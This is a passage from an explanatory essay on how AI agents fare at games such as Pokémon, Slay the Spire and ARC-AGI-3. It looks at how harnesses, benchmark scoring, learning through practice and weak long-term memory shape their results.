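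Some language-model agents lost on time or fell back on cruder methods when the clock ran low, so the results exaggerate the gap in judgement. The organisers later added a ladder with almost unlimited time, where language models played only each other, and estimated each model's chance of beating a random opponent.

Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, scored 13% in the newer harness and 42% in an older one called PokéChamp, which adds a search through possible moves. Gemma 3 4B scored 25% and 47% in the same two harnesses. The much larger DeepSeek V3 scored 43% in the newer harness, slightly below Gemma 3 4B with search. Much of the small models' apparent skill in PokéChamp came from the search.

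A program can play well without a language model. Amber Eye, an engine trained only on the card game Slay the Spire, won 90 of 100 games at the top difficulty after 13.8 million games of practice. AlphaDefect, a similar program for Slay the Spire 2, wins about 80% of the time at Ascension 10, according to AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生*. At that difficulty level, enemies hit harder, gold is scarcer and the player has to beat two final bosses in a row.

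AlphaDefect learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Its developers rewarded it for climbing a floor or beating a boss, and adjusted the rewards for particular characters. Its training took 14.2 billion decisions. Each of the six playable characters needed a separate network, so AlphaDefect does not even show that skill with one character carries over to another.

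The general agent in Planned Obsolescence's harder forecast would get about 50 hours of practice at the same game. Even at one decision every five seconds, it would make only 36,000 decisions in that time. AlphaDefect may well play better than an agent that met the forecast, but its play would be far weaker evidence of general ability.

### Two games of Pokémon Red with Jev

In September 2026, two developers separately tried using Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, to play Pokémon Red. Jev receives a list of options with some facts about each, and returns a choice and a confidence figure. It is not a language model, and it cannot read the screen or write text.

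Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that Andrew Boyd's version reached the Hall of Fame, the end of the game, on 23 September, after less than a week. While Jev played, Claude Opus 5 read the game log and rewrote the options and facts that Jev would see next. The harness's change log reached 474 entries, most of which described a failure and its fix. Jev had walked into one closed entrance 53 times and used the same ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. Useful tips from viewers also went into the options.

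Boyd founded a company that sells a platform for building agents, so he had a reason to present the run as a success for Jev. But the run seems to be better evidence about Opus 5, which diagnosed hundreds of failures in Jev's play and helped to fix them. Running the finished harness again with options picked at random would help show how much Jev's choices contributed. If that run also reached the Hall of Fame, Jev would deserve almost none of the credit.

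Christian Mathiesen's experiment shows how much the list of options helped. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. He then wrote a harness that reads the game's memory and lists the legal options for Jev to choose from. By his estimate, this version costs about $1 to $1.70 for 24 hours of play. In qingze's run, Fable 5 had to decide everything itself, and the run cost about $11 an hour.

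### Should the harness be minimal?

People who prefer a minimal harness want to know what the model itself can do. If two models use the same plain harness and one gets further, the difference probably comes from the models. Hershey added tools for Opus 4.7, and one commenter on the model's win said that changing the harness "seemed to kind of defeat the point".

The developer of a plain harness also has fewer ways to build in knowledge of the game. Someone who has watched a model fail at a puzzle for weeks will find it hard to add a tool that isn't influenced by that puzzle.

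The main objection is that agents used at work also have harnesses. *Continual Harness* (milkkarten, 2026) even calls long tasks of this kind "a harness problem, not a model-scale problem". On this view, coding agents such as Claude Code work because of the instructions, memory, saved skills and helper agents around the model.

An employer who wants invoices matched will connect the agent to the accounts software rather than make it work from screenshots. Testing an agent with a minimal harness therefore understates what a company could deploy, possibly by a lot if the harness lacks something as basic as memory.

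milkkarten's slogan overstates the point, however. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes a harness, developed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, that had automatic pathfinding, a list of past achievements and a second model to explore on the first one's behalf. Its developer concluded that all this helped somewhat but did not make the models amazing at Pokémon. The gaps between models in the same harness, in both the Emerald race and *SpeedrunBench*, point the same way.

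A fair test of a model's general ability would give it working memory and ordinary tools, but no help based on what developers learned from watching models fail at that particular game. Law exams have similar limits. Candidates work without the colleagues and library they will later have, but they can remember earlier questions, and few people think working alone makes the exams useless. A test of what a business could deploy should allow all the help the business would pay for, and report what that help cost.

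### Who builds the harness for the next job?

If people have to build a new harness for every job, a good result in one job is weak evidence about most of the others. Boyd needed 474 changes for one old game with a fixed story, memory that software can read and an obvious ending. An accounts department, by contrast, has its own software and exceptions, and suppliers who change their invoice format without warning.

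The harness may also need rebuilding for a new model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on long tasks even when the harness summarised the earlier work. The company had to start the model afresh with a handover document, which made the system more complicated, slower and more expensive to run.

Models increasingly build some of the software around them. milkkarten says that a person edited Gemini's harness in the early Pokémon runs, but that by Pokémon Crystal the model was naming its own strategies, writing tables to solve puzzles and saving tricks for reuse. A model that does this during its own run should get the credit, just as a person gets credit for making a good spreadsheet.

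Continual Harness, the system that came out of this work, starts with a minimal harness. Another model call rereads the record of play and edits the instructions, notes, skills and helper agents without restarting the game. The project's documentation, copied in Gitpedia's *Continual harness*, contrasts this with a hand-built harness that had a damage calculator and a curated list of goals. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that 62% of the agent's actions on the 25 ARC-AGI-3 games came from skills it had saved itself. He also wants stricter checks on the evidence behind the system's edits. Without them, a mistaken rule could be saved as a skill, much as Claude's plan to black out was saved to a file.

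*Self-Harness* (2026) provides similar evidence from outside games. A model reads records of its own attempts and proposes limited changes to its harness, and the system keeps only those that pass a test. With each model and the scoring held fixed, success rates rose for all three models on all three sets of tasks, which covered command-line work, software repairs and everyday apps. In one example, the original harness let the agent stop before it had written the required answer file, and the edited harness made it write and check the file.

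These gains depend on having tasks with known answers. To use the method on invoices, a company would first have to collect a few hundred old ones and decide how each should have been matched. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) points out that a small model may also need a stronger one to edit its harness. The company would then have to pay for both models, at least while the harness is being built.

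Whether a better harness is worth building depends partly on the price of better models. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that improving a coding harness used to feel silly, because the next model would cost the same or less and fix most of the problems. Claude Fable 5 changed that. Willison thought its high price had made it less popular, and in July 2026 it received 8% of what customers of the card company Ramp spent on Anthropic's models, compared with 28% for the older Opus 4.8. When the best model is expensive, a business with thousands of similar invoices has good reason to pay for a harness that lets a cheaper model process them, but a harness for a task that comes up twice a year is probably not worth paying for.

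## Can agents learn a game they do not already know?

An agent that could learn an unfamiliar task by doing it would need much less software built around it. AI researcher and ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made this ability central to his definition of intelligence. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposed judging a system by how efficiently it learns new skills rather than by how skilled it already is.

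By that standard, a person who matched AlphaDefect's win rate at Slay the Spire 2 after a few hundred hours would be far more intelligent than the program, which needed to practice over billions of decisions. Chollet also wanted to account for what a system knows before it starts, because developers can build skill into a system as well as train it.

Pokémon is a poor test of whether agents can learn an unfamiliar game, because a model may have learned much of it from published walkthroughs. A tester can count the turns the model takes, but can't tell how many more it would have needed without the walkthroughs.

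Games that nobody has written about avoid most of this problem. ARC Prize built 135 of them for the benchmark it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Following Chollet, it defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This standard differs from being able to do most professional work, because a model trained separately for every office job might do the work well and still be slow to learn new skills.

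### A game with no instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The grid changes only after the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it to recreate a target picture in the top left.

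The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones, so the player has to apply what they have already learned.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept the rest hidden. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 hidden games, which are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. ARC Prize had reason to worry that models would learn its games in training. Its earlier puzzles used a number for each colour, and Gemini 3 referred to the correct colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar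 puzzles, then train on the solutions. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it.

### How wasted actions lower the score

For each level the agent finishes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the agent needed, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent gets 25% for the level. At 50 actions it would get 4%, and ARC Prize stops the agent at about that point to save money. An agent that uses fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, but the bonus can't make up for levels it didn't finish.

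Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth five times as much as the first. An agent that clears the first two levels in as many actions as a person and then gets stuck scores 20% for the game, or 5% if it takes twice as many actions. The percentages are therefore not shares of games won. An agent would score 0.50% if every game had five levels and it cleared only the first level, the tutorial, each time, using nearly four times as many actions as a person.

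Only moves that affect the game count as actions. An agent can reason as long as it likes between moves, so the score measures how much it has to try out, not how much computing it needs. That fits Chollet's idea fairly well, but it omits costs an employer would notice. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

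The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game without having seen it before. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who finished it, so it describes players who were doing fairly well.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, but this does not mean that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human baseline for its models to be compared against, but we would expect an average well below 100% when a game needs only two finishers out of ten to be included.

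### Three ways to misread a game

Early models scored below 1%. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common patterns.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another used the paint. It never combined these actions to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

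Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. In a game about combining keys, GPT-5.5 thought it was playing Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its guess that "the central object might be the ball". The model then used its actions to test that idea. Knowing many games can hurt a player, at least if it assumes that a game that looks familiar has the same rules.

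The remaining pattern was winning a level for the wrong reason. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake happened not to matter on that level. On the next, where the player had to match shapes and push them, Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made much the same mistake with its blackout strategy in Pokémon, when it treated a return to the clinic as proof of progress.

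Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory and acting on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified the mirrored movements but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

Some of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the harness. OpenAI later found that the official harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every action, leaving only the moves and some brief notes. A model that has to work out the game again each turn will naturally keep reconsidering what game it is playing. However, ARC Prize asked GPT-5.5 for fuller explanations during this analysis, which may have helped it remember. Lost memory explains Opus 4.7's behavior less well, since that model stuck to its theories.

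### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced the first score above 1%. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported roughly double Opus 5's score in September. All these scores are for the hidden games in ARC Prize's own plain set-up, which it now calls the Standard harness.

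| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Between March and July 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Between March and July 2026 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between March and July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By 29 July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |

The early and late scores are not strictly comparable. ARC Prize changed its instructions when it tested Opus 4.8, inviting models to carry information from one turn to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The new instructions could account for some of the first small gains, but not for the rise from 1.5% to 62.7%, which came after the change.

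The newer models seem to have kept better track of the rules. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before, according to The Decoder. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. One note recorded the turn, the character's coordinates, and the fact that the character was facing west and carrying nothing. Others listed the order in which to lengthen and shorten parts of a mechanism.

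In the run where it could keep its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that AI would still use many more actions than people even after it could finish the games. ARC Prize observed that once the best models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do.

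### The 99.9% score and the argument about AGI

OpenAI had objected to the official harness in July, before Astra's release. The harness discarded private reasoning and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping its reasoning and summarizing the oldest messages instead of dropping them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Both runs used the same games, so the gain is still informative, although ARC Prize warns against using the public games to measure progress.

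According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It tested Astra in both the standard set-up and its Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long records. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

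Allowing the agent to keep its reasoning seems reasonable, because a human tester remembers why she pressed the last key and the adapter contains no hints about any game. ARC Prize's example of unhelpful tailoring is a Duke University harness whose developers had worked on a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and left it at 0% in another. Astra's gain, by contrast, appeared across 55 games that OpenAI's engineers were not supposed to have seen.

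The adapter score led to an unfair comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and that its own coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the launch, saying that when people look back to decide when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model" (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for that was lacking.

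The choice of harness matters less to this disagreement than the coverage suggests. Even if Astra had scored 99.9% in the Standard harness, it would have shown only that it can learn one kind of game, with a small grid, a few controls, fixed rules and a definite ending. ARC Prize's definition of AGI is broader, covering any skill a person can acquire. The result is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't work out unfamiliar rules by experiment, which looked plausible in March. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can learn something with no clear measure of success, such as how to manage a difficult client.

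### Playing one board game over and over

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person a few minutes. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents improve over a much longer period. It had them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The game relies mostly on cards, so poor vision doesn't handicap the agents much.

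Each playthrough covered the first five days of the game's story, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agents had the rulebook, a card database, a map and a place for notes. They played 10 or 30 times, and Epoch told them that only the last fifth would count, so they could experiment before that.

The agents showed no visible improvement. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 objectives out of 21. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but that advantage was there from the start. Epoch guessed that a new human player would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on the first attempt, so the agents began quite well for beginners.

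Much of the trouble came from fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so the deck serves as both health and remaining time. A careful player deals with dangerous creatures before pursuing an objective, but the agents often rushed ahead without doing so.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
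| Expert | 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

The agents also wasted their chances to experiment. Before each playthrough the player builds a deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, but the agents mostly kept to a few, so they couldn't find out whether the others were better. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many types as two older models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

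Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide containing everything one experienced player could think of. With it, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch considered modest for what was nearly an answer key. Epoch later wrote a guide with a recommended deck and explicit steps, which had a larger effect. The agents could evidently use lessons that were specific enough, so much of their difficulty was probably in working out such lessons themselves.

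### What later models did with the practice

The expert figure at launch came from one experienced player looking back at a recent playthrough. Epoch has since recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game and paid them to play under conditions similar to the agents'. Two dropped out early, and the best of the rest completed all 21 objectives, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The recruits came from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, so they may not be typical players.

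Epoch also found a better way to measure learning, which is to run the same model twice. In the first run, the model gets ten playthroughs, and only the last two count. In the second, it gets just two and is told to score as high as it can straight away. The difference between the best scores from each run measures the benefit of the extra practice. When outside auditors reviewed the benchmark at the end of July 2026, the difference was about zero or negative. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

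The result had changed by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. This is the most direct evidence so far that agents can get better at an unfamiliar game by playing it, without retraining. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because Epoch had also clarified its instructions in August and now usually runs each test only five times. The gains also seem to have levelled off early. Having 18 playthroughs instead of 10 made little difference, whereas a person may need dozens to master the game.

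GPT-6 Astra's first scores were much higher than earlier models', partly because it had found a card that let it avoid most of the game's problems with fatigue and travel. Epoch's best human player used the same card. Other models had played the card without identifying how powerful it was. Epoch banned it from later tests, saying it wanted to measure learning in general rather than the discovery of "one weird trick".

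Banning the card makes the game a better test of steady improvement, but finding such a card is also part of learning a game. If Astra found it by experimenting over several playthroughs, the ban removed a good example of learning. But if Astra saw the card's value on first reading it, the original score mainly reflected skill it already had. Epoch reports that even with the ban, the best models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

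### Slay the Spire

Epoch's SpireClimb, announced in November 2026, gives a similarly optimistic picture. According to Epoch's summary, agents win over 90% of games in the easiest setting and up to 20% in the hardest. These results show that agents now play competently, but a win rate alone doesn't show whether an agent improved between its first game and its last.

A smaller project, AgenticSTS, tested for that improvement directly in Slay the Spire 2. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that the project's agent won 3 of 10 games at the easiest level without any stored knowledge, and 6 of 10 with a library of tactics. Human players win 16% of the time at that level, according to the developers.

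The doubled win rate is weak evidence of learning. With only ten games on each side, luck alone would produce a gap that large in the library's favour nearly one time in five. The library's tactics were also written by hand or generated from templates, so it was closer to Epoch's strategy guide than to something the agent had learned. In a more relevant comparison from the same project, agents that kept learning between games reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, while those that didn't stopped at levels 2 to 4.

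OpenAI also cited GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised a guide to it. But the first Slay the Spire is famous, and a player who knows it well has a considerable head start in the sequel.

### Practice, starting skill or training for the test?

A newer model may do better at an unfamiliar game because it learns more while playing, because it started with better general skills, or because its developer trained it on similar games, and we can't tell from the final score which of these explanations apply.

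There is now some good evidence that agents learn during play. One piece is Epoch's comparison of ten playthroughs with two. Another is that Astra scored 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it couldn't keep its private reasoning. If Astra had recognised the games from training, losing its reasoning from a few moves earlier should have lowered its score less. But the lost reasoning may also have included its plan and position, which a player needs even in a familiar game.

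Progress on Earthborne Rangers up to July came mainly from better starting skill, since newer models scored higher without improving through practice. Better starting skill probably explains part of the later gains too. Those gains still count, because a model that starts out better at forming and checking theories will learn a new game faster. Chollet wanted to measure that ability while excluding prior knowledge of the particular game or of many near-copies.

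It is hard to rule out that the models were trained on near-copies of the games. ARC Prize released 25 example games in March, and two companies' models made very large gains within about five months. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Training may have already given it routines for this sort of game, or it may have reasoned in visible notes instead. But Astra also did much better at Earthborne Rangers, a text-based card game with almost nothing in common with the ARC-AGI-3 grids, and training narrowly aimed at one would be unlikely to help much with the other. OpenAI could still have trained for both, or for a wide range of games, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

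A tester could learn more by changing what the keys do in a public ARC-AGI-3 game while keeping its look the same. A model that works out the rules from what happens on screen should need a few extra actions, while one that relies on having seen the game would tend to keep using the old controls. The tester could also delete an agent's notes halfway through a long series of games and see whether its play falls back to its initial level.

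To account for training aimed at a whole type of game, the tester would need a new type, designed after the model's training had ended and unlike the published benchmarks. Repeating Epoch's comparison of two and ten playthroughs on such a game would show how well the model starts and how much it improves with practice, but it would be expensive. Epoch has halved the number of runs in its larger experiments to make room for other tests, and it dropped the 18-playthrough runs partly because of their cost.

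## What does weak long-term memory mean for longer work?

Practice at a board game helps an agent only if its notes preserve what it learned. The same is true when an agent does a job, but a job can last for years, and people never write down much of what they learn in it.

A language model stores what it learned in training as a huge set of numbers called weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, these don't change while people use the model, so telling it that it did well has no lasting effect. Whatever an agent learns at work has to be kept as text outside the weights, and the harness has to show the model that text again for it to affect the model's later work.

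### Following one email through an agent's memory

The simplest place to keep a fact is the context window, but it fills up quickly. Suppose each action in a game uses 1,500 tokens, the small pieces of text or image that a model processes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run of 35,000 actions would then use 52.5 million tokens. A window of one million tokens would hold about 2% of that, or the last 667 actions. At that run's pace, those actions would cover less than three hours of play out of about 140.

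Harnesses therefore add summaries, notes and search. Suppose an agent sends out a company's invoices, and a client, Harlow, emails to ask for its March and April invoices to go to Leeds while its London office is closed. While the email is in the context window, the model has its full text but may still overlook it, because models get less accurate as the window fills. The Decoder says researchers call this problem "context rot".

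When the context window is full, the model writes a summary and the harness drops the original. The summary might read "Harlow invoices go to Leeds", which will be wrong from May. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a real case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Claude Code would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out why they had made it.

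A notes file lasts longer because the agent saves it outside the context window and can reread it. But the agent has to decide what to save before it knows what it will need. If it copies the line about Leeds from the summary, the mistake will stay in the file after the conversation ends.

Once there are too many notes to reread, the harness has to search them and show the model only the passages that look relevant. This is called retrieval. A search for "Harlow" would find the note about Leeds, but a search for "unpaid invoices" might not. If the client later sends a correction, the search could return the old note without the new one.

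### Trusting a false note

In May, the agent reads its note and sends the invoice to an office that no longer expects it. When no payment arrives, it might write "Harlow pays late". That note would seem to explain the missing payment and make the agent less likely to check the address. Errors like these can accumulate over a long task, and each false note makes the next one look more reasonable.

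Claude's blackout strategy in Pokémon became entrenched in a similar way, even though Anthropic had just given Claude a better memory system, with short-term and long-term files it could edit and archive. A viewer quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* thought the files helped Claude find its way, but argued that no memory system could save an agent that wrongly decides it has reached its goal and then deletes its notes about getting there.

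Part of what looks like weak memory is poor judgement about what to write down, which more storage won't fix. Recording where each note came from and when it expires would help. "Leeds until end of April, per email of 3 March" is hardly longer than the false version. Testing a note before saving it would also help, but that is easier in a game than with a client.

### AgenticSTS: a new prompt for every decision

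Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, tested an agent that plays Slay the Spire 2 without ever seeing a log of its earlier moves. Instead, the harness writes a new prompt for each decision from five layers of memory.

| Layer | What it holds | Can it change between games? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's role and how to answer | No |
| Type of decision | How to describe a fight, a map or a shop, and the format for legal moves | No |
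| Game rules | Facts about cards, enemies and events | Only when the game changes |
| Past games | Summaries of earlier games | Yes |
| Skills | Advice for particular kinds of situation | Yes |

The harness also keeps a short plan for the current game. The part of the prompt that the harness rewrites stays at around 5,000 tokens, however long the game lasts. A typical game takes about 80 minutes. The model makes 67 major decisions in that time, while simple rules or a faster model handle roughly 500 smaller ones.

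Cheng and colleagues ran ten games at the easiest level with each of five versions.

| Version | Wins in 10 |
|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no skills or past games | 3 |
| Full prompt, no skills or past games | 4 |
| Full prompt and handwritten skills | 6 |
| Full prompt and skills made from templates | 6 |
| Full prompt, handwritten skills and past games | 6 |

Ten games a side are too few to rule out luck. If the skills made no difference, a gap at least as large as three wins against six, in either direction, would still appear about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. Taken together, the versions with skills won 18 of 30 games and those without won 7 of 20, and a gap that large would still appear by chance about 15% of the time. If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, a test would need roughly 40 to 50 games a side to have a good chance of detecting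 the difference.

The comparison adds the skills but also changes the prompt. With the same full prompt, the skills raised the number of wins only from four to six. Adding summaries of past games didn't raise it.

Agents that kept learning between games reached higher difficulty levels, which is better evidence. In that test, an agent moved up a level after each win and retried the level after each loss, so the agents that kept learning won at levels the others never reached. However, the test records the highest level attempted, and an agent that keeps retrying tends to climb higher the more games it gets.

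Cheng and colleagues also ran two publicly available agents that resend a growing log with every move. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that made AgenticSTS's main decisions. Each agent lost all five of its games. Their prompts grew from about 9,000 tokens to as many as 500,000 within one game. For each point scored, they used 66 to 90 times as many new tokens as AgenticSTS.

Six wins in ten against none in ten would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred, so the difference is probably not luck. But the growing log may not be the cause either, because one of the rival agents kept attempting invalid moves and AgenticSTS had different settings for how long the model thinks. The cleanest test would be to put a growing log into AgenticSTS itself, which Cheng and colleagues leave for later work.

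AgenticSTS shows that an agent can win a long game without rereading its history, as long as the harness supplies the right facts. Slay the Spire 2 makes this fairly easy, because the current cards, health and enemies are most of what the player needs to know. Office work can depend on information that isn't on the screen, such as what a client said months before the agent opens their invoice.

The game also makes it easier to check new skills. When AgenticSTS draws a lesson from a lost fight, it tests the lesson in three trials, and the lesson must help in at least two and do harm in none. After further checks, it rejects most of these lessons or merges them into existing ones. A company can't replay a client meeting three times to check whether its agent learned the right lesson.

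If a company switches models, its old agent's notes might not help the new model. When Cheng and colleagues gave memories built up by Gemini to two other models, Qwen's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, but DeepSeek's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Each average comes from only five games, and neither model won any of them.

### Why employees get better

Patel thinks missing memory is a large part of why companies find it hard to get humanlike work out of language models. He spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays for his podcast, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what worked for the audience, but he had no way to give a model that kind of experience.

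He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Better instructions would help a little, but nobody would learn to play well.

Patel's tasks were short, so weak long-term memory can affect short tasks as well as long ones. An agent can do a ten-minute job badly if the standard for doing it well developed over months of working together.

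Patel's evidence is one person's experience with models from mid-2025, and some of the poor results may have come from bad writing. But after he rejected a few paragraphs and showed the model his own versions, he found its next suggestions good. This suggests the model could do the work once it had feedback on what he wanted. It lost that information when the session ended, and Patel still hired a person.

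### Zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of memory a requirement. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its test covers ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 57%, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. One sample task for this ability is to format a balance sheet to match a new standard discussed earlier in the week.

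A model in a suitable harness could look up the new standard in its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a missing ability. They think a long context window is too expensive and unreliable to replace memory over days or weeks. An employer might not care whether the agent remembers the standard or looks it up, as long as the balance sheet is right. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

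Researchers also disagree about how much the zero should count. Because the score has ten equal parts, a system could score 90% without being able to retain anything new. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether such a system could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also uses a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together, so one very low score pulls down the result. For example, GPT-5's working memory scores 43.8 out of 100 on an ordinary average of its four parts but 1.9 on the geometric mean, because one part is zero.

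Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that the total could be misleading and recommend publishing the separate scores. The separate scores are also more useful than the total to someone deciding whether to use an agent for a job, since different jobs depend on different abilities.

### Could better tools make up for it?

The most direct solution would be a longer context window. In a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers the argument that if new employees need six months to become productive, one could "fit those six months into the context window". At the rate in the Pokémon illustration, six months of full-time work would take about 390 million tokens. Office work in plain text might need far fewer, since not every click would have to be recorded.

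Patel doubts that a larger context window would be enough. He argues that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new situations, whereas a window only accumulates material. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models may get worse when they work with longer contexts than they were trained on. A large window would therefore also have to be usable throughout its length.

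Companies could also write more down, as they already do for new staff, and much of what a bookkeeper needs to know would fit in a manual. An agent might also learn a procedure by watching someone. *AlphaDefect* (2026) mentions DemoEvolve, a project that used recordings of human play to improve an agent's harness for Slay the Spire 2. On games the agent had not seen before, the average floor it reached rose from about 18 to 29. The saxophone comparison probably exaggerates how hard it is to teach office work this way, since more of the work consists of text, though experts still can't write down habits they don't know they have.

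Memory tools can keep some records for an agent. Anthropic has one that saves important information in files, and a feature that clears old search results from the context window. In the company's own test, a 100-round search used 84% fewer tokens. That makes long tasks cheaper, but it doesn't show that the agent kept the right information.

The remaining option is to retrain the model regularly on its recent work, but new training can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes several ways to reduce it, such as mixing old examples into the new training or limiting how much the most important weights can change. Google has built a prototype called Hope in which some parts of the model change quickly and others slowly. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said that Google's results don't solve forgetting, and that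 a model that keeps changing may behave differently for different users. A company that checked an agent's accounting work in January would have to check it again after each update.

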